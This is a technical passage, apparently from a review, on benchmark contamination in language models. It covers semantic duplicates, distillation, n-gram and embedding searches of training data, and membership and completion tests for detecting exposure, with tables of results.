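| MuSR | 66.0% | Semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5% | 86.0–87.9% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 36.9% | Exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | Semantic duplicates | 28.0–39.2% | 28.4–36.8% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 46.4% | Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% |
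| MBPP | 46.4% | Semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by up to 22 points on items whose duplicates the model had never trained on. Recall of particular items cannot explain that gain, so the model must have learned something that applied across the benchmark. Some of this may have come from the teacher's reasoning, since a better teacher produced larger gains. Training on texts similar to MuSR items but not duplicates of them barely changed the score. On ZebraLogic, training on semantic duplicates did not raise scores and sometimes lowered them. Olmo 3's earlier training had included exact copies of about half of that test set, so many of the "unseen" puzzles were not new to the model.

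Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain shallow if it extends to other items in the benchmark but not to related benchmarks. Their evidence that gains don't extend to related benchmarks is weaker. Olmo 3's score on the comparison test for MuSR did not change, but it was close to chance, and the comparison test for ZebraLogic consisted of science questions. Accuracy on HumanEval, a programming benchmark related to MBPP, rose from 55% to 67% after training on semantic duplicates of MBPP.

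The researchers also tested a dose they considered realistic, fine-tuning three base models on 10,000 examples that included four semantic duplicates for each of 125 MuSR items. After ten passes through the data, accuracy on the other 125 items was 10 to 11 points higher than after clean fine-tuning. For Olmo 3, part of that gap came from a drop in the clean model's accuracy. The researchers based the dose on the frequency of MBPP duplicates, but they had found no natural duplicates of MuSR. The dose may therefore be realistic for a simple programming task but much too high for an elaborate reasoning problem.

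Gains on unseen items make an easy-to-hard result harder to correct. Even if an experimenter removes every duplicated test item, the score on the rest may still be inflated because the model was trained on duplicates of the removed items.

### Where contamination ends and learning begins

*FictionalQA* (2025) informally defines contamination partly by the harm that inflated scores do to a benchmark's value for ranking models or making decisions. Under this definition, whether exposure counts as contamination depends partly on what someone wants to conclude from the score. Practice on thousands of arithmetic problems is an ordinary way for a model to learn school arithmetic, but it makes the test less informative about whether the model can reason through an unfamiliar kind of problem.

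*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes leaked test items from task contamination, in which the pretraining data contain a benchmark's training examples. It compares a model trained on three arithmetic word problems, which may need real reasoning to solve another, with a model trained on 10,000, which may only be completing a familiar pattern. It is hard to say how many examples it takes for pattern completion to replace reasoning, and the same difficulty arises with human students.

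In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt examine how one model can outscore another because its developers trained it on more material resembling the test, even if neither model had access to the test itself. To correct for this, they fine-tune every model on the same task data before testing. If two models score 50% and 65% before this fine-tuning and 70% and 71% after it, most of the original gap came from unequal training on such material. If both scores rise but the gap stays at 15 points, that explanation is less likely.

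The correction depends on having suitable training data. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that fine-tuning the same base model on different reasoning datasets can produce substantially different scores. For some benchmarks, the available training data don't match the test. MMLU's training questions, for example, focus on reading comprehension, while its test covers knowledge from many fields. The study proposes a form of reinforcement learning that gives models the same preparation without a separate training set.

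In an easy-to-hard experiment, the training data shared by the models would have to contain only easy problems, because the experiment tests what models can do without training on answers to hard ones. Easy training already gives a model some familiarity with the task, which may account for part of its gain over the zero-shot baseline. A base model with plenty of earlier practice will have less to gain, so comparing base models after easy training is fairer than comparing their zero-shot scores. Easy training does not remove the advantage of memorized test items, however, and Kocyigit and Yildirim found that further training on a benchmark's training problems could increase that advantage.

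Easy-to-hard research also needs stricter limits on training exposure than most benchmark studies do. A model that learned from thousands of other hard problems with expert solutions may genuinely solve a new one, and the test need not be considered contaminated. But its success would be weaker evidence that training on easy problems alone is enough to solve hard ones.

### Training data written by a contaminated teacher

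Developers often train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", which is called distillation. If the teacher has memorized a benchmark, some of the increase in its score might pass to a student that never trains on the test questions.

Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024), in *Data Laundering*, tested an extreme case. They trained teacher models on test questions from GPQA, the graduate-level science benchmark, and then trained student models to match the teachers' output probabilities on medical exam questions. A tiny student based on BERT, an older language model, scored 74% on GPQA, compared with 26% after ordinary training on the medical questions. Students based on Llama 3.2 scored between 30% and 39%, but the study has no clean Llama students for comparison. The teachers' probabilities also gave the students much more information than written answers would have.

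*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) included students that trained only on text. A teacher fine-tuned on GPQA answered 3,000 general questions unrelated to the benchmark, and students trained on its answers gained 3 to 7 points on GPQA. In another version, the teacher produced only sequences of numbers, and the students gained 2 to 4 points.

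For one student, the researchers repeated the procedure with a clean teacher. The student gained 5 points from the contaminated teacher's written answers and nothing from the clean teacher's. With number sequences, it gained 3.5 points from the contaminated teacher and 2 from the clean one, a difference of three questions on a 198-question test. Before training, all the students had scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, and most of the results come from a single training run. The effect of written answers is plausible at this scale, but the evidence for number sequences is weak.

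Luo et al. (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation as Decontamination?*, conclude that distillation usually removes most of the effect of a leak. Across eight classification benchmarks, students of contaminated teachers gained less than models trained directly on the test data, and the inflation was statistically significant in only two cases. The inflation grew when the researchers increased the difference between the training and test data, which may help explain the large effect in *Data Laundering*, where the students trained on medical questions and took a test in other sciences.

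That conclusion may not extend to a teacher that writes practice problems for the student. A teacher that has memorized a hard mathematics test could include some of the test's problems in the new training set, either word for word or with the details changed. The student would then train on full solutions to test items, or on semantic duplicates of them, even if its developers had never used the test.

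## Searching the training data for test problems

If a developer publishes a model's training corpus, researchers can search it for the test problems. They usually use n-gram search, which finds runs of n consecutive words or tokens that a test item shares with a training document. In *LLEMMA*, Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) searched part of the training data for Llemma, their pair of mathematics models with 7 and 34 billion parameters. Sun and colleagues later used Llemma in prominent easy-to-hard experiments, so the search covers some of the training data relevant to their results.

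### How an n-gram search works

Researchers first normalize the text so differences in formatting don't hide a match. *MixtureVitae* (2025), a paper on an open pretraining dataset, describes a typical procedure. It converts characters to a standard form and letters to lower case, splits the text into tokens, and drops very common words. It also removes exam instructions and other boilerplate, along with any n-gram that a benchmark's test questions share with its training questions.

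The next choice is n, the number of words in each n-gram. Short n-grams match a lot of unrelated text. In *Koala*, Vu, He and colleagues (2023) looked up a quiz answer, "plastic bags floating in the ocean", in public training data for the language model OPT. The Reddit portion contained "in the ocean" 163,343 times, "floating in the ocean" 2,078 times and the full phrase twice. Long n-grams are more specific, but small edits are more likely to stop them from matching. A 40-word problem contains 11 30-grams, and changing any one of the middle 20 words stops all of them from matching. With n = 13, the same problem has 28 n-grams, and changing one word affects at most 13. Many searches use 13, following the developers of GPT-3, whereas Azerbayev and colleagues used 30.

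Rereading a whole corpus for every query would take too long, so researchers build an index. A suffix array lists every position in the text in the alphabetical order of what follows it, so a computer can look up a phrase like a word in a dictionary. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a compressed relative of this structure to index 46 terabytes of web text in 50 days on one machine. *WirelessMathBench-XL* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) indexed the benchmark instead. Its 4,027 problems on wireless communication contain about 311,000 distinct 13-grams, and one workstation could compare these with 12.9 billion 13-grams from RedPajama, a public corpus that includes arXiv preprints. A company could run the same program on private training data without disclosing the data.

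Counting hits requires a rule for when an item counts as exposed. Azerbayev and colleagues counted any item that shared a single 30-gram with a document. Xu and colleagues used a proportion:

η = (50-character substrings of the item that occur in the corpus) / (all its 50-character substrings)

A new substring starts at each word. An item is classed as clean if η is below 20%, dirty if η is at least 80%, and suspicious in between. The study found non-trivial contamination in 12 of 24 benchmarks, and most of the contaminated questions appeared with the correct answer.

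They found the highest rate, up to 40%, for SQuAD, a reading comprehension test. For such tests, however, they searched for the passage that the questions are about. A passage from an encyclopedia will match the encyclopedia even if nobody leaked the questions. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports the same pattern in a 13-gram search for 12 benchmarks. Nine had matches for under 0.3% of their items, and the matches for the other three were mostly with passages and did not reveal answers.

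The share of test items with a match in the training data determines how far a score could be wrong, so a small share of matching documents doesn't show that contamination is negligible. *FLUX* (2026) describes overlap in its corpus as negligible because only 243 of about 62 million documents matched a benchmark, but those 243 documents matched 517 test items.

### Matches that are only notation

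Mathematical writing is full of standard expressions, so documents can match even when they have little else in common. Li and colleagues used the dates of their sources to estimate how often this happens. The RedPajama papers end in March 2023, so a problem based on a later paper cannot match its own source. The table gives the share of problems in their 800-item test set with at least one hit.

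| n | Problems from later papers | Problems from earlier papers |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64.5% | 74.9% |
| 10 | 23.6% | 29.2% |
| 12 | 6.8% | 7.2% |
| 13 | 3.1% | 5.6% |
| 15 | 1.3% | 1.0% |

At n = 8, almost two thirds of the problems that could not match their source still had a hit. Some of these hits may come from related papers that share passages, but the highest hit counts came from notation. The problem with the most hits, 159 across 75 documents, matched because it used the standard notation for a graph, G = (V, E).

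The last column also suggests that the search misses most exposure to the source papers. RedPajama has about 1.56 million arXiv papers and probably includes most of the older sources, yet at n = 13 the search flagged only 5.6% of the problems based on them. Li and colleagues generated the problems from equations and definitions that a language model extracted from the papers, so the wording often differed from the original. They also left the answers out of the search.

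Removing the 30 flagged items changed every model's score by less than one point. As Li and colleagues point out, a small change was almost inevitable. Answering all 30 items correctly would have added at most about half a point to the scores of the five strongest models.

### What the Llemma matches contained

Azerbayev and colleagues searched two parts of Llemma's training data: OpenWebMath, which contains 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, and a smaller collection of mathematical code. About 7% of the 5,000 problem statements in the MATH test set shared a 30-gram with this data, compared with 0.6% of the reference solutions. Almost all of the matches for problem statements were in the web pages. Only two GSM8K problems had a match.

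They then read 100 of the web pages that matched a problem statement. All 100 were about the same problem as the test item. Forty-nine pages reached the correct answer by a different solution from the reference, and one gave the reference solution. Nine had a missing or incorrect answer, and the other 41 had no solution, only lists of problems, discussions or hints. A search for reference solutions would therefore have missed almost all of the 50 pages that gave the correct answer.

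Searches for shorter n-grams produced false matches. A 20-gram search paired two problems that both begin "A number is selected at random from 1 through 100, inclusive", but the task in one is to find the probability that the number divides 50, and in the other the probability that it is a perfect square. With 10-grams, the solution to a geometry problem matched a page about graphics programming because both contained the standard rotation matrix.

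The choice of corpus matters at least as much as the choice of n. Li and colleagues searched the arXiv papers for 13-grams from 500 MATH problems and found matches for only five, even though a 13-gram is easier to match than a 30-gram. The problem with the most matches shared a generic arithmetic sequence with the papers. Competition problems appear far more often on homework and discussion sites than in research papers.

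### Hits and accuracy at each level of difficulty

MATH problems range in difficulty from level 1 to level 5. Azerbayev and colleagues counted the hits at each level and compared the 34-billion-parameter model's accuracy on problems with and without a hit. The totals below are the standard counts of MATH test problems at each level, and using them gives the study's accuracies on non-hits to two decimal places.

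| Level | Test items | Hits | Hit rate | Accuracy on hits | Accuracy on non-hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 437 | 11 | 2.5% | 72.73% | 61.50% |
| 2 | 894 | 28 | 3.1% | 35.71% | 40.18% |
| 3 | 1,131 | 56 | 5.0% | 30.36% | 26.88% |
| 4 | 1,214 | 94 | 7.7% | 14.89% | 16.61% |
| 5 | 1,324 | 181 | 13.7% | 6.08% | 6.39% |

The hit rate is more than five times as high at level 5 as at level 1. If exposure really rises this steeply, it follows the pattern that most flattens the fall in accuracy with difficulty. But part of the rise may come from length. A text of L tokens contains L − 29 overlapping 30-grams, and a text with fewer than 30 tokens cannot produce a hit. Harder problems tend to have longer solutions, and often longer statements, so they have more chances to match. The wireless benchmark gives some idea of how strong this effect can be. It has about 127 13-grams per problem, and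 4.3% of its problems had a hit. An earlier benchmark on the same subject, with about 29 13-grams per problem, had no hits. Comparing problems of similar length across levels would help separate differences in exposure from differences in the chance of detecting it.

### What the null result shows

Overall, Llemma solved 60 of the 370 items with a hit (16%) and 25% of the rest. Most of that difference comes from difficulty, since nearly half of the hits were at level 5. If the model had solved hits at the same rate as non-hits of the same level, it would also have solved about 60. Azerbayev and colleagues found no clear relationship between hits and accuracy, and the 7-billion-parameter model gave similar results. They describe a web page with a problem about the area of a triangle and its answer, −120. The smaller model, whose training data included the page, answered 10.

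Even if the larger Llemma model had recalled the answer to every flagged problem it solved, those 60 answers would account for only 1.2 points of its score of about 24%. On levels 4 and 5, recall could account for at most 1 of its 11 points. Word-for-word overlap with these two collections therefore cannot explain much of Llemma's performance before further training.

It is harder to conclude that exposure had no effect. Chance alone could have changed the number of flagged problems solved by about 13 in either direction, or 3.5 points of accuracy. If only about half of the flagged problems appeared with a correct answer, a gain of 7 points on those problems could have gone unnoticed. The comparison is also observational, and problems that people post and discuss online may differ from others at the same level. If they are harder than average, their difficulty could hide a benefit from exposure.

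The model may also have been too weak, or trained on the test problems too few times, for recall to matter. Judging by the proportions in the training mixture, the larger model was trained on the web pages about twice and the smaller one about seven times. A flagged problem matched about two pages, and perhaps one of them gave the answer. Schaeffer and colleagues found that ten or fewer copies of MATH barely raised the scores of their small models, so a null result here is unsurprising. A stronger model could make better use of a partly remembered solution, and fine-tuning might bring out answers that the base model rarely produces. Azerbayev and colleagues tested Llemma with four solved examples in the prompt and did not repeat the comparison after fine-tuning.

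### The earlier check on Minerva

In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) used a different kind of search to check the training data of Google's Minerva, an earlier mathematics model. They chose 100 MATH problems that the 62-billion-parameter version had solved, taking those on which its repeated attempts agreed most, because they expected any memorized problems to be among these. They compared each question and answer with 500-character chunks of the mathematical web pages in the training data, using BLEU, a machine-translation metric that measures shared short phrases. They then read the 250 closest documents. Many came from homework-help sites, but none contained any of the 100 questions.

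The two checks had different chances of finding a match, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the 7% hit rate for Llemma. Problems on which a model's answers agree with one another are mostly easy, and at Llemma's hit rate for levels 1 and 2, the researchers would have expected only about three matches among 100. At that rate, a search would find none by chance about one time in 20. BLEU may also have ranked some true matches too low, because a page with the same question but a different solution shares fewer phrases with the reference. The models were trained on different web data, too. Lewkowycz and colleagues acknowledge that some MATH problems are online but say that these did not get through their data collection.

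Both teams also looked for copying in the models' solutions. For 160 of the 5,000 test problems, Minerva produced at least one correct solution very close to the reference solution. These solutions were usually short. Discarding the solutions most similar to the references had little effect on Minerva's accuracy. A search of the web pages for 30-grams from Llemma's solutions found 13 hits, nearly all of them common number sequences such as the Fibonacci numbers or a list of consecutive integers.

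### Searching by meaning

A reworded problem can escape all of these searches, and a comparison like the one for Llemma then counts it as a non-hit. If exposure helps, this raises accuracy on the non-hits and shrinks the measured difference between hits and non-hits. Translated problems can escape too, so *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) removes test items from the English training text before translating it into 36 languages.

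Embedding search can find many of these items. It measures how similar two texts are by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, a and b:

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

A value near 1 indicates similar content, but not necessarily the same problem. In the Olmo 3 data, Spiesberger and colleagues found that 60–85% of the sampled matches with a similarity above 0.8 were duplicates, compared with almost none at the lower end of the closest 0.1%. For ZebraLogic, most of the close matches that weren't exact copies were much easier puzzles of the same type. Puzzles like these would be legitimate training data in an easy-to-hard experiment, so similarity alone is not enough to determine what to remove.

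The language model that Spiesberger and colleagues used to judge the closest matches also made mistakes. It missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs and 17% of the MBPP pairs in which human annotators had decided that one task included the other.

They also ran standard filters on the confirmed duplicates. A 13-gram filter caught 6% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.1% of the MBPP ones. All the filters together, including reproductions of those used for GPT-4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Olmo 3, caught 11% and 0.6%, respectively. These figures may understate what the filters would catch in raw text, since Olmo 3's developers had already filtered the corpus. However, that filtering had also missed the exact copies of ZebraLogic puzzles in the reinforcement learning data, an error the developers have since corrected.

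Embedding search is also slow. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight high-end processors to process 260 gigabytes. At that rate, processing the 46 terabytes that Xu and colleagues indexed would take almost a year. Spiesberger and colleagues searched a 1% sample of the pretraining data, and a search of that size has a 99% chance of missing a duplicate that occurs only once.

### Data that nobody outside can search

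Developers of most leading models keep their training data private, so outsiders can only search public corpora that may resemble it. Finding no test problems in several corpora can be weaker evidence than it seems, because the corpora may contain the same documents. Li and colleagues found that the arXiv portions of Dolma and Llemma's Proof-Pile-2 were copied from RedPajama, so searching all three arXiv portions gave no more evidence than searching one.

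Even Llemma's training data are only partly public. Azerbayev and colleagues published Proof-Pile-2, the mathematical data they added, but they started from Code Llama, a version of Llama 2 trained further on 500 billion tokens of code. Llama 2's pretraining data remain undisclosed. A search of Proof-Pile-2 therefore cannot rule out that a MATH problem appeared in the earlier data, word for word and with its answer.

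## Detecting exposure from a model's behaviour

Researchers outside a company can test its model for exposure to a benchmark even when they cannot search its training data. A model tends to assign higher probabilities to text it has trained on repeatedly than to comparable new text, and it may reproduce the repeated text from a short prompt. Five kinds of test use these effects.

| Test | What the tester needs | What the tester measures |
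|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Token probabilities | The probability of an item's least likely tokens |
| Order | Token probabilities | Whether the published order of the items is more probable than shuffled orders |
| Context | Token probabilities | Whether another item from the same benchmark lowers the model's confidence |
| Completion | Generated text | Whether the model reproduces the rest of a problem from its first part |
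| Continuation | Generated text | Whether the model goes on to write out other test items |

Anyone can compute token probabilities for a model with published parameters. If a company offers a model only through its own service, the company decides which probabilities outsiders can see.

### Likelihood tests

Membership inference means deciding whether a particular text was in a model's training data. The simplest test uses the model's average loss on the text. Min-K%, a refinement from Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, looks only at the tokens that the model found hardest to predict. If M is the K% of tokens in a text x with the lowest probabilities, then

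Min-K%(x) = (1/|M|) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over the tokens xᵢ in M

Suppose K is 20 and a problem has 20 tokens, so M contains four of them. If the model gives those four tokens probabilities of 1%, 2%, 5% and 5%, the score is about −3.6. If it gives them 20%, 30%, 30% and 40%, the score is about −1.2. The tester classifies a text as seen if its score is above some threshold.

Min-K% relies on the assumption that unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model assigns low probability, and that familiar text contains fewer. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) used Min-K% to argue that its own datasets were largely absent from the models' pretraining data, but it prints the decision rule backwards, with high scores counting as unseen.

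The assumption fails for unseen text made up of common words. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that Min-K% tends to class such text as training data. In easy-to-hard research, an easy problem in everyday language could therefore score higher than a hard one full of unusual notation, even if the model had trained on neither. A later version, Min-K%++, adjusts each token's score using the probabilities of the alternatives, but this requires the model's probabilities for its whole vocabulary. Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024) point out in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* that rewording also defeats Min-K%, because it changes the sequence of tokens.

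### Membership tests on comparable texts

To find out whether a membership test works, researchers need texts that were in the training data (members) and texts that were not (non-members). Shi and colleagues used WikiMIA, a collection of Wikipedia pages about events. *Gap-K%* (2026), which also uses WikiMIA, explains that the collection's labels depend on dates. A page about an event after the training cutoff cannot be a member, but it will also contain names and facts that no earlier text mentions. A test could therefore separate the two groups by how recent the events are, without detecting membership.

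Researchers usually report the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the test gives a randomly chosen member a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried a range of tests on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on a public corpus called the Pile. In most settings the tests barely beat guessing. Where tests had appeared to succeed, Duan and colleagues traced the success to differences between members (texts in the training data) and non-members, such as coming from different periods. They attribute the poor results to the models having made only a few passes over a very large corpus, and to the fuzzy boundary between members and non-members. For example, a new remainder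 problem in mathematics may share most of its wording with hundreds of old ones.

Later results are similar. In *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026), Min-K% had average AUCs of 56% to 62% across five open models, depending on text length, and 53% to 58% on paraphrases. Min-K%++ did no better overall.

Hayes and Shumailov (2025) used a stronger method, LiRA, in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. LiRA compares the target model with many reference models that the tester trains for the purpose. It detected signs of training-data membership in models with up to a billion parameters, but the AUC stayed below 70% in practical settings. Few outsiders could afford to train comparable reference models for a large commercial system.

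A detection method with an AUC of 70% is of little use for cleaning a benchmark. Suppose that 100 of 500 benchmark items are exposed, that the scores of exposed and clean items follow normal distributions of equal variance, and that the threshold is set to wrongly flag 5% of clean items. The method then flags about 18 exposed items and 20 clean ones. Removing them leaves 462 items, of which 82 are exposed. This lowers the exposed share only from 20% to 18%.

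Pooling many texts helps much more. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, argue that membership tests work on large language models, but only when multiple documents are assessed together. Even if a test had an AUC of only 60% on single items, the average scores of 500 seen items and 500 comparable unseen items would differ by more than five standard errors. However, a slight difference in style or difficulty between the two sets would add up in the same way, so the tester needs unseen items from the same source. A benchmark that has been public for years may not have any.

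### The published order of a benchmark

In *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) compare a benchmark with shuffled copies of itself, so they don't need a second set of items. Benchmark makers usually publish the items in a file with a fixed order. If that order is arbitrary and the model has never trained on the file, the model should not systematically give that order a higher probability than others.

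The tester puts all the items into one long text and computes its log-probability, first in the published order and then in many random orders. The permutation p-value is

p = share of random orders whose log-probability is higher than that of the published order

Without contamination, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A tester who reports contamination whenever p is below 0.05 will therefore wrongly flag about 5% of clean benchmarks. Few other methods in this field have a known false-alarm rate. With m random orders, p cannot fall below 1/(m + 1), so reaching 0.01 takes at least 99 shuffles. The model has to process the entire benchmark for each shuffle. Oren and colleagues reduce this computation by dividing the benchmark into shards and combining the results.

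The guarantee depends on the published order being arbitrary. If the benchmark's makers sorted the problems by topic or from easy to hard, each problem would help predict the next, and a model could assign the published order the highest probability without having seen the benchmark.

The test also misses scattered leaks. Palavalli and colleagues observe that methods based on dataset order assume the test set entered the corpus unmodified and in one piece. The MATH problems that Azerbayev and colleagues found in Llemma's training data were on separate web pages. Training on those pages could teach a model individual solutions without teaching it the benchmark's order.

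### Context that lowers confidence

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test called Contamination Detection via Context (CoDeC).

1. Compute the average log-probability of the tokens in a benchmark item x.
2. Put another randomly chosen item from the same benchmark in front of x, and compute the average for the tokens of x again.
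3. Subtract the first average from the second to get Δ(x).
4. Repeat for the other items and report the share for which Δ is negative.

For a dataset D with N items, the score is therefore

CoDeC(D) = (number of items with Δ(x) < 0) / N

An example from an unfamiliar benchmark should raise a model's confidence, because it gives the model useful information about style, vocabulary and format. A model that has trained on the benchmark should gain little from the example, which may also disrupt a memorized sequence. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as strong evidence of contamination and scores below 60% as no evidence. They recommend comparing several models on the same benchmark, because very varied datasets can produce scores of up to 60% without any exposure.

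On models with known training data, CoDeC separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUC of 99.9%, against 78.5% for Min-K%. These figures are for whole datasets, not single items. As with WikiMIA, one concern is that the seen and unseen datasets came from different sources. The seen group included Wikipedia, computer code and research papers, while the unseen group included many benchmarks released later. Whatever the model trained on, seeing one benchmark question probably helps it predict another more than seeing one random web page helps it predict the next.

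Two further experiments partly answer this objection. Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned four models on particular datasets, which changed the models' exposure while keeping the datasets the same. The score for each dataset rose above 90%. They also followed OLMo 7B through pretraining. Scores started near 50% for every dataset, and by step 10,000, about 2% of the way through, the scores for seen and unseen data had clearly separated. But fine-tuning on a dataset exposes a model to it far more than a few copies in a web corpus would, so the experiments don't show how well the test detects a small leak.

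CoDeC also responds to related data. After fine-tuning on some MMLU questions, a model appeared highly contaminated on other MMLU questions it had not trained on. In an easy-to-hard experiment, training on easy problems could likewise raise the CoDeC score on hard problems from the same benchmark, even if the model had never seen them. The experimenter should therefore run CoDeC on the base model. Even then, a high score could come from earlier training on the benchmark's public training problems.

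The method failed on OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, which scored above 99% on every dataset. The model's training for chat and reasoning had left it poor at continuing ordinary text, and its confidence fell even when the context was an exact copy of the target. A tester who tried only one benchmark would have mistaken the high score for evidence of contamination.

### Completing a problem from its first part

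Partial-prompt completion is a more direct test of recall. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used it while investigating why training with random rewards had raised the mathematics scores of Alibaba's Qwen models. They gave each model the first 40%, 60% or 80% of a problem, always took the most probable next token, and counted how often the model reproduced the rest of the problem exactly.

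Given the opening of one MATH-500 problem, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B supplied the rest of the question, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and correctly answered 7. Meta's Llama3.1-8B wrote a different question, about divisors.

The table compares Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen2.5 specialized in mathematics, with Llama3.1-8B. AMC and AIME are American school competitions, Minerva Math is a set of science and mathematics questions published in 2022, and the LiveMathBench problems are from a May 2025 release.

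| Test set | Items | Qwen, 80% shown | Qwen, 60% | Qwen, 40% | Llama, 80% shown | Llama, 60% | Llama, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 65.8% | 54.6% | 39.2% | 17.8% | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| AMC | 83 | 55.4% | 42.2% | 36.1% | 4.8% | 0% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 56.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 16.7% | 0% | 0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 2.9% | 0.4% | 0% | 2.2% | 0% | 0% |
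| LiveMathBench | 100 | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 5.0% | 0% | 0% |

Models can guess the endings of some problems they haven't seen. Qwen and Llama both came out before AIME 2025, but given the first 80% of each of its 30 problems, Qwen completed five and Llama three. AIME problems often end with a stock request to add two numbers. Given only the first 60%, neither model completed any, so completions at that length are better evidence of recall.

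The comparison between the two AIME years is the most informative. The competition and its style were the same, but Qwen completed six of 30 problems from 2024 and none from 2025. If the six completions had been equally likely to come from either year, the chance of all of them coming from 2024 would have been about 1%. Llama is a weaker control because it differs from Qwen in mathematical ability as well as in training data. But the 51-point gap between the two models on MATH-500 is much too large to explain by better guessing, especially since they performed alike on LiveMathBench.

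Public availability did not guarantee recall, since Qwen completed only one of the 272 Minerva Math problems at 60%.

Wu and colleagues also counted correct final answers to the unfinished problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 72.2% of MATH-500 from the full text and 53.6% from the first 60%. Llama solved only 1.6% from the full text, so its 2.4% on the unfinished problems is a poor comparison. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, a version fine-tuned to follow instructions, is a fairer one. It solved 43.6% of the full problems and 15.0% of the unfinished ones. A model can evidently solve some unfinished problems because the missing text adds little or because the model guesses a likely number, but Qwen kept about three quarters of its full-text score, compared with about a third for the instruction-tuned Llama.

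Qwen did not always correctly answer the questions it recalled. Given 80% of the text of each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, it reproduced the rest of 17 but answered only four of the 30 correctly. It also answered four correctly when given 40%, 60% or all of the text.

The completion test works best on a base model prompted in plain text. With Qwen's official chat template around the prompt, accuracy on the unfinished MATH-500 problems fell from 53.6% to 20.2%. In the newer Qwen3 series, when given 60% of each problem's text, the 14-billion-parameter base model completed 43.6% of the MATH-500 problems, while the post-trained version completed 7.4%. Both solved 74% of the full problems. The test cannot show whether post-training erased some of the memorized text or only made the model less likely to continue it.

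### Continuing into other test items

A completion test gives the model part of the target text, so the model may be able to guess the rest. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) avoids this with a continuation test, which looks for test items that are not in the prompt. It gave four base models each benchmark question with a few solved examples, and made them keep generating text after the answer. A match had to include the complete question, all its options or other accompanying text, and the reference answer. Paraphrases and equivalent formulas did not count.

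Given one HumanEval programming problem, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next four in order with their reference programs, including a misspelling of "example" as "examble". Given an OpenBookQA science question, it reproduced 14 of the next 15 items completely. The matching order suggests that its training data included the test files themselves, not only web pages about single questions.

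The table gives the share of each test set that a model wrote out at least once.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU | <0.1% | <0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| MATH-500 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
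| WinoGrande | 12.7% | 12.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |

The WinoGrande matches are false alarms. The benchmark consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers, so a model given one sentence in its prompt can easily write the other. The similar match rates across all four models support this explanation.

The zeros for MATH-500 are only limited evidence that the training data were clean. The rates on the question text alone were between 0% and 2%. The models could generate only 1,152 tokens after each prompt, and the researchers searched the output only for the 500 selected problems. A model that had memorized the original MATH test set in order would mostly write out problems from the other 4,500, which the search would miss. Wu and colleagues had found a completion rate of 54.6% on the same 500 problems, but they used a different model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and an easier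 test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* notes that a rate of zero does not establish that the training data were clean.

### The Anti-Hack score

The study's name for a score recomputed with every written-out item marked wrong is the Anti-Hack score:

Anti-Hack = original score − (written-out items answered correctly / all items)

Averaged over 20 benchmarks, ERNIE's score falls from 85.17 to 68.55, moving it from first to last among the four models. MiMo falls from 80.01 to 75.03, Hy3 from 79.86 to 78.55 and DeepSeek from 77.95 to 76.48.

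Counting every memorized item as a failure overcorrects, as it did on GSM8K. On OpenBookQA, ERNIE drops from 98.6% to 14.2%, even though it correctly answered 71 of the 73 questions it did not write out. False matches also lower the score. Each model loses 10 to 13 points on WinoGrande, and that loss makes up more than a third of the average loss for DeepSeek and Hy3.

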